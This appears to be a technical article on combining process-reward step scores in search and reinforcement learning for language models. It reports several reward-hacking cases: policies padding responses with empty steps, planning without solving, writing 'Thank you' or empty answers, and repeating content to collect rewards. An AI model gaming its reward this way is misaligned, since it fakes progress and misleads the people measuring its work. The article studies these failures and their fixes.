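ReST-MCTS* favors some paths over others during the search, where its value formula determines which branches the policy finishes. It doesn't rank the finished paths by a combined score before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models for two rounds, each time continuing from the previous round's model. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.6% and then 29.0% for a Llama model, and from 22.3% to 24.8% and then 26.5% for a Mistral model. On MATH, though, the Mistral model's accuracy fell to 24.4% in the second round after rising from 29.3% to 31.1% in the first. Two other self-training methods also left this model at about 24% on MATH after two rounds,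 so the tree search isn't the obvious cause, but without the response lengths it is hard to say whether a change in the form of the responses contributed.

rStar-Math averages step values, but this mean is not necessarily neutral about length because a step's value depends on its position in the tree. A right final answer adds 1 to every step on its path and a wrong one subtracts 1, and a step's value is its total divided by its number of visits. Early steps on a hard problem have low values because many attempts that passed through them failed, while a later step that only successful attempts have passed through has a value of 1.

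Suppose two correct solutions share their first two steps, with values of 0.2 and 0.5, and every later step has a value of 1. If one solution has four steps and the other eight, their means are 0.68 and 0.84, so the longer one is chosen. The mean therefore tends to favor long endings on hard problems. *PROPA* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of average to pick a final answer at test time, though it trains its policy online.

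From the third round on, rStar-Math's step scorer supplies a starting value for each step, which can dampen this effect. The scorer learns from pairs of steps, and for all but the final step, both steps in a pair follow the same earlier text, so the number of steps can't distinguish them. For the final step, Guan and colleagues compare the complete solutions that have the highest mean values with those that have the lowest, and these can differ in length.

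The policy's accuracy on MATH when answering without search rose from 58.8% before training to 69.6% after the first round and 78.4% after the fourth. To compare sources of training data, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on two correct solutions per problem from each source. Accuracy was 72.4% with randomly sampled solutions, 73.4% with solutions that a whole-response scorer ranked highest, and 78.4% with solutions from the tree search. The search also generated its text differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

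Fine-tuning also changed the form of the responses. Each step consists of a short explanation and a piece of Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. The policy learns to write this way on every problem. On GSM8K, whose grade-school problems hardly need code, the policy's accuracy without search fell from 91.6% to 88.4% after the first round and recovered only to 89.7%. Guan and colleagues also report that the system sometimes abandons a poor approach partway through and starts again, although the training text contained no instruction to do so. They give examples but don't say how often this happens.

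A later rise in average length would be hard to interpret even if the researchers had published it. The search found a right answer for 60% of problems in the first round and 90% in the fourth, and for Olympiad-level problems the share rose from 21% to 81%. Harder problems probably need longer solutions, so the training text could get longer without any bias in the selection. A fair comparison would use the same problems in every round. The paper's token counts, such as 5,453 per solution for MATH, include all the text generated during the search, so they don't measure the length of a finished response.

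STAIR has the model rate its own final answer rather than each step. The model scores the answer's helpfulness, *H*, and safety, *S*, from −1 to 1, and the reward is *S* × *H* + 2*S*. A safe and helpful answer gets 3, while a harmful answer gets −3 if it is very helpful to the attacker and −1 if it is useless. For each step, the search averages the rewards of all attempts that pass through it.

Over three rounds, a Llama model's score for resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers rose from 0.65 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Training once on data from all the prompts reached only 0.73, so searching again with the improved policy helped far more than using all the data at once. The loop is meant to produce such gains, but it would amplify a preference for length in the same way. Zhang and colleagues do control the format of the text. Before the first round, they fine-tune the model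 on responses that GPT-4o has rewritten into titled steps, and they add a small imitation term to the later training to preserve that format.

### The length term inside preference training

Preference training can introduce a length effect of its own, even if the selection has none. DPO has no separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward, which Zhang and colleagues write as

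β × log(probability of the response under the trained policy ÷ probability under the reference policy),

where the reference policy is the model before this training and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response's reward rises above the rejected one's. Because of the logarithm, the reward is a sum over tokens, like a translation's score.

Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and β is 0.1. If training makes every token in both responses 1% more probable, the preferred response's reward rises to about 0.20 and the rejected one's to about 0.10. The loss falls, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If the preferred response were the shorter one, the same change would increase the loss, and making every token slightly less probable would reduce it.

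Whether extra length raises or lowers the reward thus depends on the sign of the terms, as it does when a pipeline adds up step scores. Extra tokens raise the reward if they have become more probable than under the reference policy and lower it if they have become less probable.

STAIR uses this loss without length normalization, but the effect is limited because both sides of each pair share the same earlier steps. Those steps cancel, so the sums cover only one step each. If the preferred step has 60 tokens and the rejected one 40, a 1% change moves the difference in rewards by 0.02 instead of 0.10. But the final answer also counts as a step, and its length can differ widely between the two sides. A preferred refusal may take one sentence while the rejected harmful answer takes a page. For a harmless question, the preferred answer may well be the longer one.

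With length normalization, the 1% change in the example affects both rewards equally and cancels out. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a well-known method of this kind, also drops the reference policy and rewards the average log-probability of a response's tokens. Averages are much smaller in magnitude than sums, so β has to be larger. Dividing by length also reduces the weight of each token in longer responses during training, so a token in the 200-token response gets half the weight of one in the 100-token response.

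Normalization removes only the length term that the loss adds. If nearly every preferred response in the dataset is longer than its rejected partner, the policy can still learn to write longer responses. As in translation, highly predictable tokens also raise the average, so a stock phrase that the policy is almost certain to complete can raise a response's average without making the response better.

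Ordinary fine-tuning also gives long examples more influence if it sums the loss over tokens. In a dataset with equal numbers of 4-step and 12-step solutions, and steps of similar length, three quarters of the tokens come from the 12-step solutions.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores and tree search

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) and tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and its January 2025 report lists them as unsuccessful attempts. It gives three problems with PRMs. First, steps in general reasoning have no clear definition. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for reranking responses or guiding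 a search, but not worth the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's objection to tree search is that text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek limited how far each node could be extended, which risked trapping the search among mediocre solutions. The search also depends on a value model to guide every step, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train one accurate enough for the policy to keep improving from its own searches.

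*rStar-Math*, from the same month, reports four successful rounds of such a loop. The two results are compatible because rStar-Math uses small models on mathematics problems with known answers, while DeepSeek wanted a method for a far larger model and for reasoning in general. rStar-Math also runs each step's code, which removes many bad branches before any learned scorer evaluates them.

DeepSeek still used the simplest form of selection. Partway through R1's training, it sampled several responses per prompt, kept the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them for fine-tuning. It also discarded responses that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This selection used no aggregation rule, but discarding long paragraphs favors a particular form, and fine-tuning teaches the model that preference as it would any other.

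Developers of the leading models of 2026 disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to say how much of it is text produced by search. Training on such text is widespread among researchers. The late-2025 survey by Wei and colleagues covers tree search as a source of training data for mathematics, software repair, web navigation, medicine, safety and image reasoning. Work continued in 2026 with methods such as OPTS-TTPO.

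## Reinforcement learning on combined step rewards

DeepSeek's complaint was that a learned PRM leads to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains directly on the scores. Best-of-N selection only chooses among responses the policy already generates, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so a trick that appears in one response out of a hundred at the start of training can appear in nearly all of them by the end.

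### Why reinforcement learning adds up rewards

The *return* of a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the response. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ so that distant rewards count less, but language model training often sets γ to 1. Adding is convenient because a step's return is its own reward plus γ times the return of the next step. It also suits the games and robot tasks on which reinforcement learning developed, where rewards are amounts, such as points scored or meters walked, and the designer wants as much as possible. But PRM scores are usually judgments rather than amounts, and a solution with four correct steps isn't twice as good as one with two.

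The policy learns from the *advantage*, which is the return minus a baseline, an estimate of the expected return. Training makes steps more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In PPO, the baseline comes from a *critic*, a second network that predicts returns. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

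Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove a preference for length. In the pencil problem, the step scores add up to 1.80 for the direct response A and 3.76 for the padded response B. If each response also earns 1 for the right answer, the totals are 2.80 and 4.76. Subtracting their average, 3.78, gives A an advantage of −0.98 and B an advantage of +0.98. The reward for correctness cancels out because both responses earn it. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the totals, which limits their size but leaves B's positive and A's negative.

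Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In a 1990s experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding toward a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

The sign of the reward matters in adversarial imitation learning, where a second network judges how much an agent's behavior resembles an expert's and the agent gets a reward at every step based on that judgment. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that an agent whose rewards are always positive learns to survive as long as possible, even when its task is to finish, while one whose rewards are always negative learns to end the episode early. The paper recommends rewards that can take either sign. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that negative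 rewards can help when the agent has to reach a goal quickly but do harm when it has to stay alive.

Step rewards can bias a language model toward writing either fewer or more steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as its reward. That reward is never positive, so a policy trained on it alone would gain by writing fewer steps. Raw PRM scores between 0 and 1 are never negative, so they reward writing more steps.

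### A small model that learned to write empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a policy trains on summed PRM scores. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its PRM score. The PRM learned from hard labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, based on eight completions per step.

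With these weights, six filler steps scoring 0.90 each earn a total reward of 5.4, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always writes its most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and a score for the whole response | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% |
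| Correct answer and normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% |
| Correct answer and normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% |

Training on summed step scores cut accuracy to less than half its starting level within one epoch (one pass through the training questions), even though the policy still earned a reward for correct answers. The number of steps and the length of the responses rose sharply. Many steps were short and contributed nothing, and as the responses grew, the policy wrote steps of a single word or an emoji.

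In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its response began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.90, and ended with steps such as "Step nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response's return was 146.42. The reward for each step is at most 1, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

The PRM was partly right here, since it gave the emptiest steps low scores. But any score above zero raises the sum, so adding even a step scored at 0.13 increases the reward. A better scorer would slow this kind of padding, but would stop it only if it gave useless steps exactly zero.

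Summing doesn't always fail this badly. In *Math-Shepherd*, PPO with step rewards from the same kind of labels raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K. The two experiments used different models and questions, so it's hard to say why only one collapsed. The length of training may matter, because the normalized scores seemed harmless after two epochs but very harmful after five.

The same failure occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques and rewarding it for matching the points that human critics made. When the reward measured only how many of those points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Also penalizing wrong critiques worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Demystifying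 Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that policies often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. The paper's reward function subtracts 0.3 from any response that reasons in circles without reaching the exact answer.

A reward for structure is less dangerous if the policy can earn it only once. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy trained with a bonus of 3.0 for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On GSM8K, the policy wrote 6.13 lines on average. Its correct responses had more lines than its wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic. These results show little sign of padding, which is consistent with the incentive because lines beyond the third earned no extra bonus, but they don't rule out subtler ways of exploiting the reward.

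### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to keep the return from growing with the number of steps. Let sₖ be the PRM's score for step *k* of a response with *K* steps.

*Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step *k* = the smaller of sₖ − η and 0

If η is 0.85, steps that score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 receive rewards of 0, −0.05, −0.15 and 0. A step lowers the total if it scores below η and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so padding with extra steps can't raise the total.

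*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

- for every step before the last two, reward = sₖ − sₖ₊₁
- for the second-to-last step, reward = sₖ
- for the last step, reward = 0

The same four scores now give rewards of 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from any step to the end, the scores in between cancel, leaving returns of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0, plus the reward for a correct answer. Each step before the last therefore gets its own score as credit, however many steps follow. Classical reward shaping also uses differences between neighboring scores, but it subtracts the earlier score from the later one.

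Delta still gives the policy some incentive to delay its final line. The final line's return is only the reward for correctness, while a filler step that scores 0.90 just before it has a return of 0.90 plus that reward. PPO may therefore favor writing the filler first, even though the return of the whole response is no higher. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because a high-scoring filler step then earns zero. This may be why the combination did best when the model always chose its most probable token. The differences are small, though, and with random sampling Clip alone did slightly better.

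| Reward | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other Qwen models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, adding the corrected step scores to the correctness reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always picked the most probable token, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points with random sampling. Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse, but it is less clear that the step scores justify using a PRM, at least when the pipeline can check the answers.

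They also compared the returns of a normal solution with those of three artificially padded versions, without training on them. The example is a word problem about sharing baseball cards. One version adds nonsense such as "Step done" to the end, another repeats a middle step, and the third repeats the sentence that states the answer. Plain summing gave much higher returns to nonsense and to repeated middle steps. Clip and Delta both limited the returns, and under Clip the return fell as the padding grew.

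The usual length corrections did worse. With a penalty for each step, solutions padded with the nonsense or the repeated middle steps still scored higher. When the answer was repeated enough times, the padded solution scored higher under both the penalty and length normalization. A fixed penalty deters only padding steps that score below it, and raising it also punishes necessary steps with moderate scores. Length normalization here turns the sum into a mean, which high-scoring padding can raise.

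### Planning without solving

When a PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, the sum can fail in the opposite way, because the policy can avoid those scores by never attempting the difficult part. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show this and propose PURE, which replaces the sum with the minimum. They trained a PRM on human labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems.

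When step rewards were summed, training collapsed within 25 policy updates. By the 80th update, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

One of their training examples shows the cause. The response has nine steps. The first three plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The table shows each step's score and its return under the sum and under PURE's version of the minimum, before any baseline is subtracted.

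| Step | Score | Sum | PURE, *T* = 1 | PURE, *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

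Under the sum, the planning steps have positive returns and all later steps have negative returns, including step 4, which scored 0.90. The update therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Over many problems, the policy learned to plan and then stop. In a trigonometry problem, for example, a trained policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never calculated a number.

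PURE defines the return of a response as its lowest step score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, because the earlier steps led to it. Steps after the worst one get zero, because they can't change the minimum. In the example, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70 and the last two would get 0.

Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule so that ordinary reinforcement learning code, which adds up rewards, can use it. They multiply each step's score by a softmax weight that is larger for lower scores:

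weight of step *i* = exp(−sᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(−sⱼ ÷ *T*) over all steps *j*

The weights add up to 1. As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight, so the weighted sum approaches the minimum score. The researchers trained with *T* = 0.1, which in the example brings the total to −0.66, close to the minimum of −0.70. With this rule, the return can't grow with the number of steps, and several good planning steps can't make up for a failed solution.

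Training with PURE stayed stable for more than 200 updates. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the runs that used a PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as a run with correctness rewards alone in about 30% as many updates.

### What the minimum doesn't prevent

Using the minimum fixed one incentive in PURE, but the policy learned to exploit two others. One came from a baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried, which subtracts the other responses' average reward per step from each step's reward. The more steps a response has, the more is subtracted from its total. For example, if the baseline is 0.20 per step and two responses each have a total reward of 0.60, a response with one step has an advantage of 0.40, while a response with five steps has an advantage of −0.40.

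The policy learned to write very long single steps. The pipeline split responses at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines, and the PRM produced only one score per response. The researchers fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response.

The other problem was responses with no reasoning, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. Every policy trained only on PRM scores eventually produced them. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Taking the minimum didn't lower the reward, because there was only one step. In the run the researchers plotted, this began at update 270, and the PRM reward rose while correctness fell sharply.

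Cheng and colleagues gave the policy an additional reward for correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. Training stayed as stable as with correctness rewards alone, and accuracy was higher for all three models. The table gives the average score of each model's best saved version over five benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Correct answers only | PRM and 10% correct answers |
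|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one competition benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The gains of two to three points for the other models are probably a better guide to the typical gain.

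Correctness rewards can also be exploited. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM scores, training collapsed at update 365, shortly after long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers began to appear. These responses earned the correctness reward, and the policy learned to repeat itself within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses that a program flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy switched to repeating the same content in different words.

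*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* discourages empty responses more directly. Its method, PROSE, trains on the minimum step score but gives zero reward to any response without a readable final answer. It doesn't check whether the answer is right. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 8.5 points on five-option medical questions, while the reward leveled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. Training on the mean step score instead brought the reward close to 1.0, but accuracy ended slightly below the untrained model's, so a nearly perfect reward may be a warning sign.

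PROSE also compares training a model on a PRM's rewards with using the same PRM to select responses. With 16 responses per question, a majority vote by the trained Llama model averaged 74.9% over four medical benchmarks, compared with 70.0% when the PRM picked the best response from the untrained model. For a Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters, selection did better, 63.3% to 61.4%. Unlike training, selection can work without improving the policy, as long as the policy occasionally writes a good response.

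### Weak steps that lead somewhere

A low-scoring step isn't always a fault, since a policy may recover from a failed attempt, but the minimum still gives the whole response that attempt's score. Li, Wang and colleagues object to the minimum for this reason in *Step-GRPO*, saying it can put too much weight on detours and draw the policy away from coherent reasoning.

They replace it with a weighted average that they call *step attention*. Each step's score pᵢ gets a bonus for coming early:

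Qᵢ = pᵢ + 1 ÷ √(*i* + 1), with *i* starting at 0

For each step *i*, the method averages all the scores pⱼ, using softmax weights that grow with Qᵢ × Qⱼ ÷ *T*, where *T* is 0.3. It then takes the mean of these averages and divides it by ln(*n* + *e*), where *n* is the number of steps.

Step attention gives more weight to high scores and early steps, so it penalizes a failed attempt much less than the minimum does. But it also gives little weight to mistakes that the policy never corrects. The three responses to the pencil problem show the difference.

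| Response | Step scores | Minimum | Step attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, direct) | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| B (right, padded) | 0.98, 0.90, 0.98, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| C (wrong) | 0.90, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The wrong response scores almost as high as the padded one, because its good first step gets most of the weight. Step-GRPO therefore depends on its separate reward for a correct answer, which counts for slightly more than the step scores (4 to 3).

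Li and colleagues compared step attention with the minimum, mean and maximum in training a small Qwen model. Responses grew steadily longer under those three rules. Under step attention, they became shorter later in training, and accuracy ended higher. This suggests that the minimum doesn't keep responses short, but it isn't good evidence that attention does, because step attention also divides the score by ln(*n* + *e*), which penalizes length. If every step scores 0.90, a four-step response gets 0.47 and a sixteen-step response gets 0.31. The comparison doesn't test the minimum or the mean with the same penalty, so the penalty alone might account for the shorter responses.

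*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that combines the share of correct steps with a verdict on the whole solution. The PRM marks each step as correct or incorrect, then accepts or rejects the solution. The share of correct steps has a weight of 0.4 and the verdict a weight of 0.6. A solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30 from the step part. Adding six correct restatements would raise this to 0.36, and merging everything into one step that the PRM marks correct would raise it to 0.40, so the formula rewards both padding and merging. The best model in *ScalePRM* used only the verdict, which doesn't depend on the number of steps. It averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers.

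### When an agent takes more turns

Padding is harder to recognize when a model acts in the world, because the extra steps may be real work. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a Linux terminal, where each turn is a command and its output. An automatic test suite checks the result, and the agent receives a single reward at the end, equal to the number of tests passed divided by 20.

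This reward is summed over tests rather than turns. The researchers used the number of tests passed instead of the share because harder tasks have more tests. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. An idle turn earns nothing, but the agent can still gain by continuing as long as it might pass another test.

In early experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns kept growing past 50, even though the researchers added a length penalty to the reward. They used no length penalty in the main run with the larger model, where turns per task grew from 10.4 to about 20.7 and leveled off after update 60. The share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

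Yang and colleagues argue that the additional turns were useful because the number of turns stopped increasing and the increase came with higher rewards and better benchmark results. The timing only partly supports this. The reward rose mainly in the first 50 updates, along with the number of turns. But the two largest later benchmark gains, to 61.8% at update 70 and 64.0% at update 110, came after the number of turns had leveled off.

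The trained model also spent many turns on tasks it couldn't solve. In a detailed evaluation on the benchmark, it averaged 94.4 turns per task, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning. On six unsolved tasks the researchers examined, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time.

In another run, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30 for a reason unrelated to the reward. The agent was supposed to summarize its history when its context filled up, but a configuration error made 98.3% of the full summaries fail. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated finished work. A length penalty would have punished it for this without restoring its memory. The average number of turns can therefore rise because of useful work, padding or forgetting.

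### Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO can change the length of responses even if the reward doesn't favor short or long ones. Every token in a response has the same advantage, and the standard loss averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) shows that when two responses have the same advantage, this division by length makes each token's influence inversely proportional to the length of its response.

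Suppose the advantage is +1 for right responses and −1 for wrong ones. The table shows the weight on each token under the standard loss and under Dr. GRPO, a version that divides by a constant, here 400.

| Response | Divided by its own length | Divided by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0100 | +0.0025 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | −0.0025 |
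| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |

The standard loss reinforces correct responses most strongly when they are short and penalizes incorrect ones least when they are long. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a policy that is usually correct therefore drifts toward shorter responses, while one that is usually incorrect drifts toward longer ones. This effect alone can make a policy write longer responses on hard problems, even without step scores.

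Another common correction averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, explains that this gives each token equal influence. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds that it creates an imbalance when right and wrong responses differ in length. If four right responses have 100 tokens each and four wrong ones have 400 each, the wrong responses account for 80% of the tokens, so training discourages wrong responses more than it reinforces right ones. Averaging within each response first avoids this imbalance, but only by giving every response the same total weight regardless of its length.

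How much this bias matters depends on the task and the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong responses roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a related method that discards more tokens from the update. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used a corrected loss to repeat an experiment on learning from right and wrong responses, and found the same performance trends. The bias is more serious in *Falcon Perception-HD*, which trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, so the standard loss pushed the model to report fewer objects.

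The loss and the step-score rule can also affect response length at the same time. The GRPO objective in *ScalePRM* divides by response length, so if responses became longer or shorter during training, either the step scores or the loss could be the cause.

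## Corrections and tests for a step-score pipeline

Every correction that translation researchers devised for short outputs has a counterpart for step scores, but two things that helped in translation are missing. Developers can estimate a translation's length from the source sentence, but they can't tell from a problem how many steps its solution needs. And a policy that trains on corrected scores can learn to exploit whatever the correction still rewards, while a translation model stays the same as developers tune the correction. Murray and Chiang argue that length corrections change the model rather than the search. In a training pipeline they literally change the model, because training adjusts the policy's weights to favor solutions with high corrected scores.

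### Translation corrections applied to step scores

| Correction | Form for step scores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by length | Mean or geometric mean | Extra steps score no better than the rest |
| Constant per step | Sum − *c* × *n* | One charge suits every problem |
| Tunable exponent | Sum of log scores ÷ *n*^α | The policy still writes as it did when developers chose α |
| Target length | No credit for steps beyond *L* | Developers can estimate how many steps a problem needs |

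Dividing the total step score by length fails when restatements score above average, as they often do. A policy can then learn to add any number of them.

Because PRM scores are positive, a constant *c* has to be subtracted for each step, whereas in translation the constant had to be added. The right value of *c* is hard to find. If ordinary steps score 0.90, twenty of them raise the total by 1.00 when *c* is 0.85 and lower it by 1.00 when *c* is 0.95. Scores also differ between problems. If steps average 0.95 on easy problems and 0.75 on hard ones, subtracting 0.85 per step rewards extra steps on the easy problems and penalizes them on the hard ones, which is probably the reverse of what the developer wants.

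Murray and Chiang's tuning rule could set the length penalty *c*, raising it when the selected responses are longer than a reference length and lowering it when they are shorter. There is no human translation to use as the reference here, but the average length of all correct responses to the same prompt could replace it. Selection would then favor neither long nor short responses on average, though the policy's usual length isn't necessarily a good one.

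The same rule doesn't work for an exponent. Murray and Chiang found that it drives α in Google's formula to infinity. Developers can instead save a pool of scored responses, re-rank it with several values of α, and keep the value at which the top-ranked responses are about as long as the average correct response. This takes almost no compute because the scores already exist, but developers need to repeat it after every training round.

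A target length, *L*, transfers worst because a problem's text doesn't determine it. The same problem may have both a four-step and a twelve-step solution. Developers could take *L* from the policy's own correct responses, but if selection favors long responses, both the responses and the target will get longer each round. Taking *L* from the original policy avoids this, but provides no target for problems that policy never solved. The policy can also pad short solutions up to the target. If *L* is 8 and a problem needs three steps, adding five steps of filler still raises a sum of positive scores.

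*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* spreads a response's length penalty over its steps according to how much each one contributes to the correct answer, rather than equally. It also cuts the text into pieces of a fixed number of tokens, and makes the pieces larger if there would be too many, so the policy can't change the number of steps by moving its line breaks. Measuring each step's contribution requires the correct answer, so the method is limited to problems with known answers.

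### Rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning has a correction that doesn't require any estimate of the right length. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a *potential*, a number Φ(s) for each state *s*. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the steps written so far, and the potential could be a value score. In *potential-based shaping*, the bonus for a step is the potential after it, multiplied by the discount factor γ, minus the potential before it:

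bonus for step *k* = γΦ(sₖ) − Φ(sₖ₋₁)

The return discounts each later bonus by another factor of γ. For three steps, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum over *n* steps *telescopes* to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential is the same for all responses to a prompt, so if the final term is too, the bonuses can't favor one response over another.

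*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates this with the cyclist who learned to ride in circles. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back add up to 2 − 1 = 1, so the cyclist can keep gaining reward without ever reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each move toward the goal, the move back also loses 3, and the pair adds up to 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without a bonus.

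The guarantee requires the return to use the same discount γ as the bonus, because otherwise the intermediate terms don't cancel. It also depends on the final state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the final term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. A response does end, so its final potential must not depend on what the policy did, and is usually set to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, but no transition follows the last step to subtract its potential. A learned potential won't be zero at the end by itself, so developers have to set it to zero there.

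How the final state is treated changes the effect the bonuses can have. Suppose the value is 0.60 before the first step. Response A reaches the answer in two steps, and response B adds two restatements that leave the value unchanged.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value after each step | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.95 |
| Sum of the values | 1.65 | 2.95 |
| Sum of the differences, final value kept | 0.35 | 0.35 |
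| Sum of the differences, final value set to 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Both versions remove B's advantage (the table uses γ = 1). With the final value set to zero, every response to the prompt gets −0.60, so the bonuses can't help choose among responses. They only help a policy learn from another reward, such as one for correct answers, by giving it earlier feedback. With the final value kept, the total ranks responses by their last score, as the last-step rule does. Extra steps can't raise the total unless they raise the final value, but a scorer that rewards a closing line like "That's correct" will still overrate the response.

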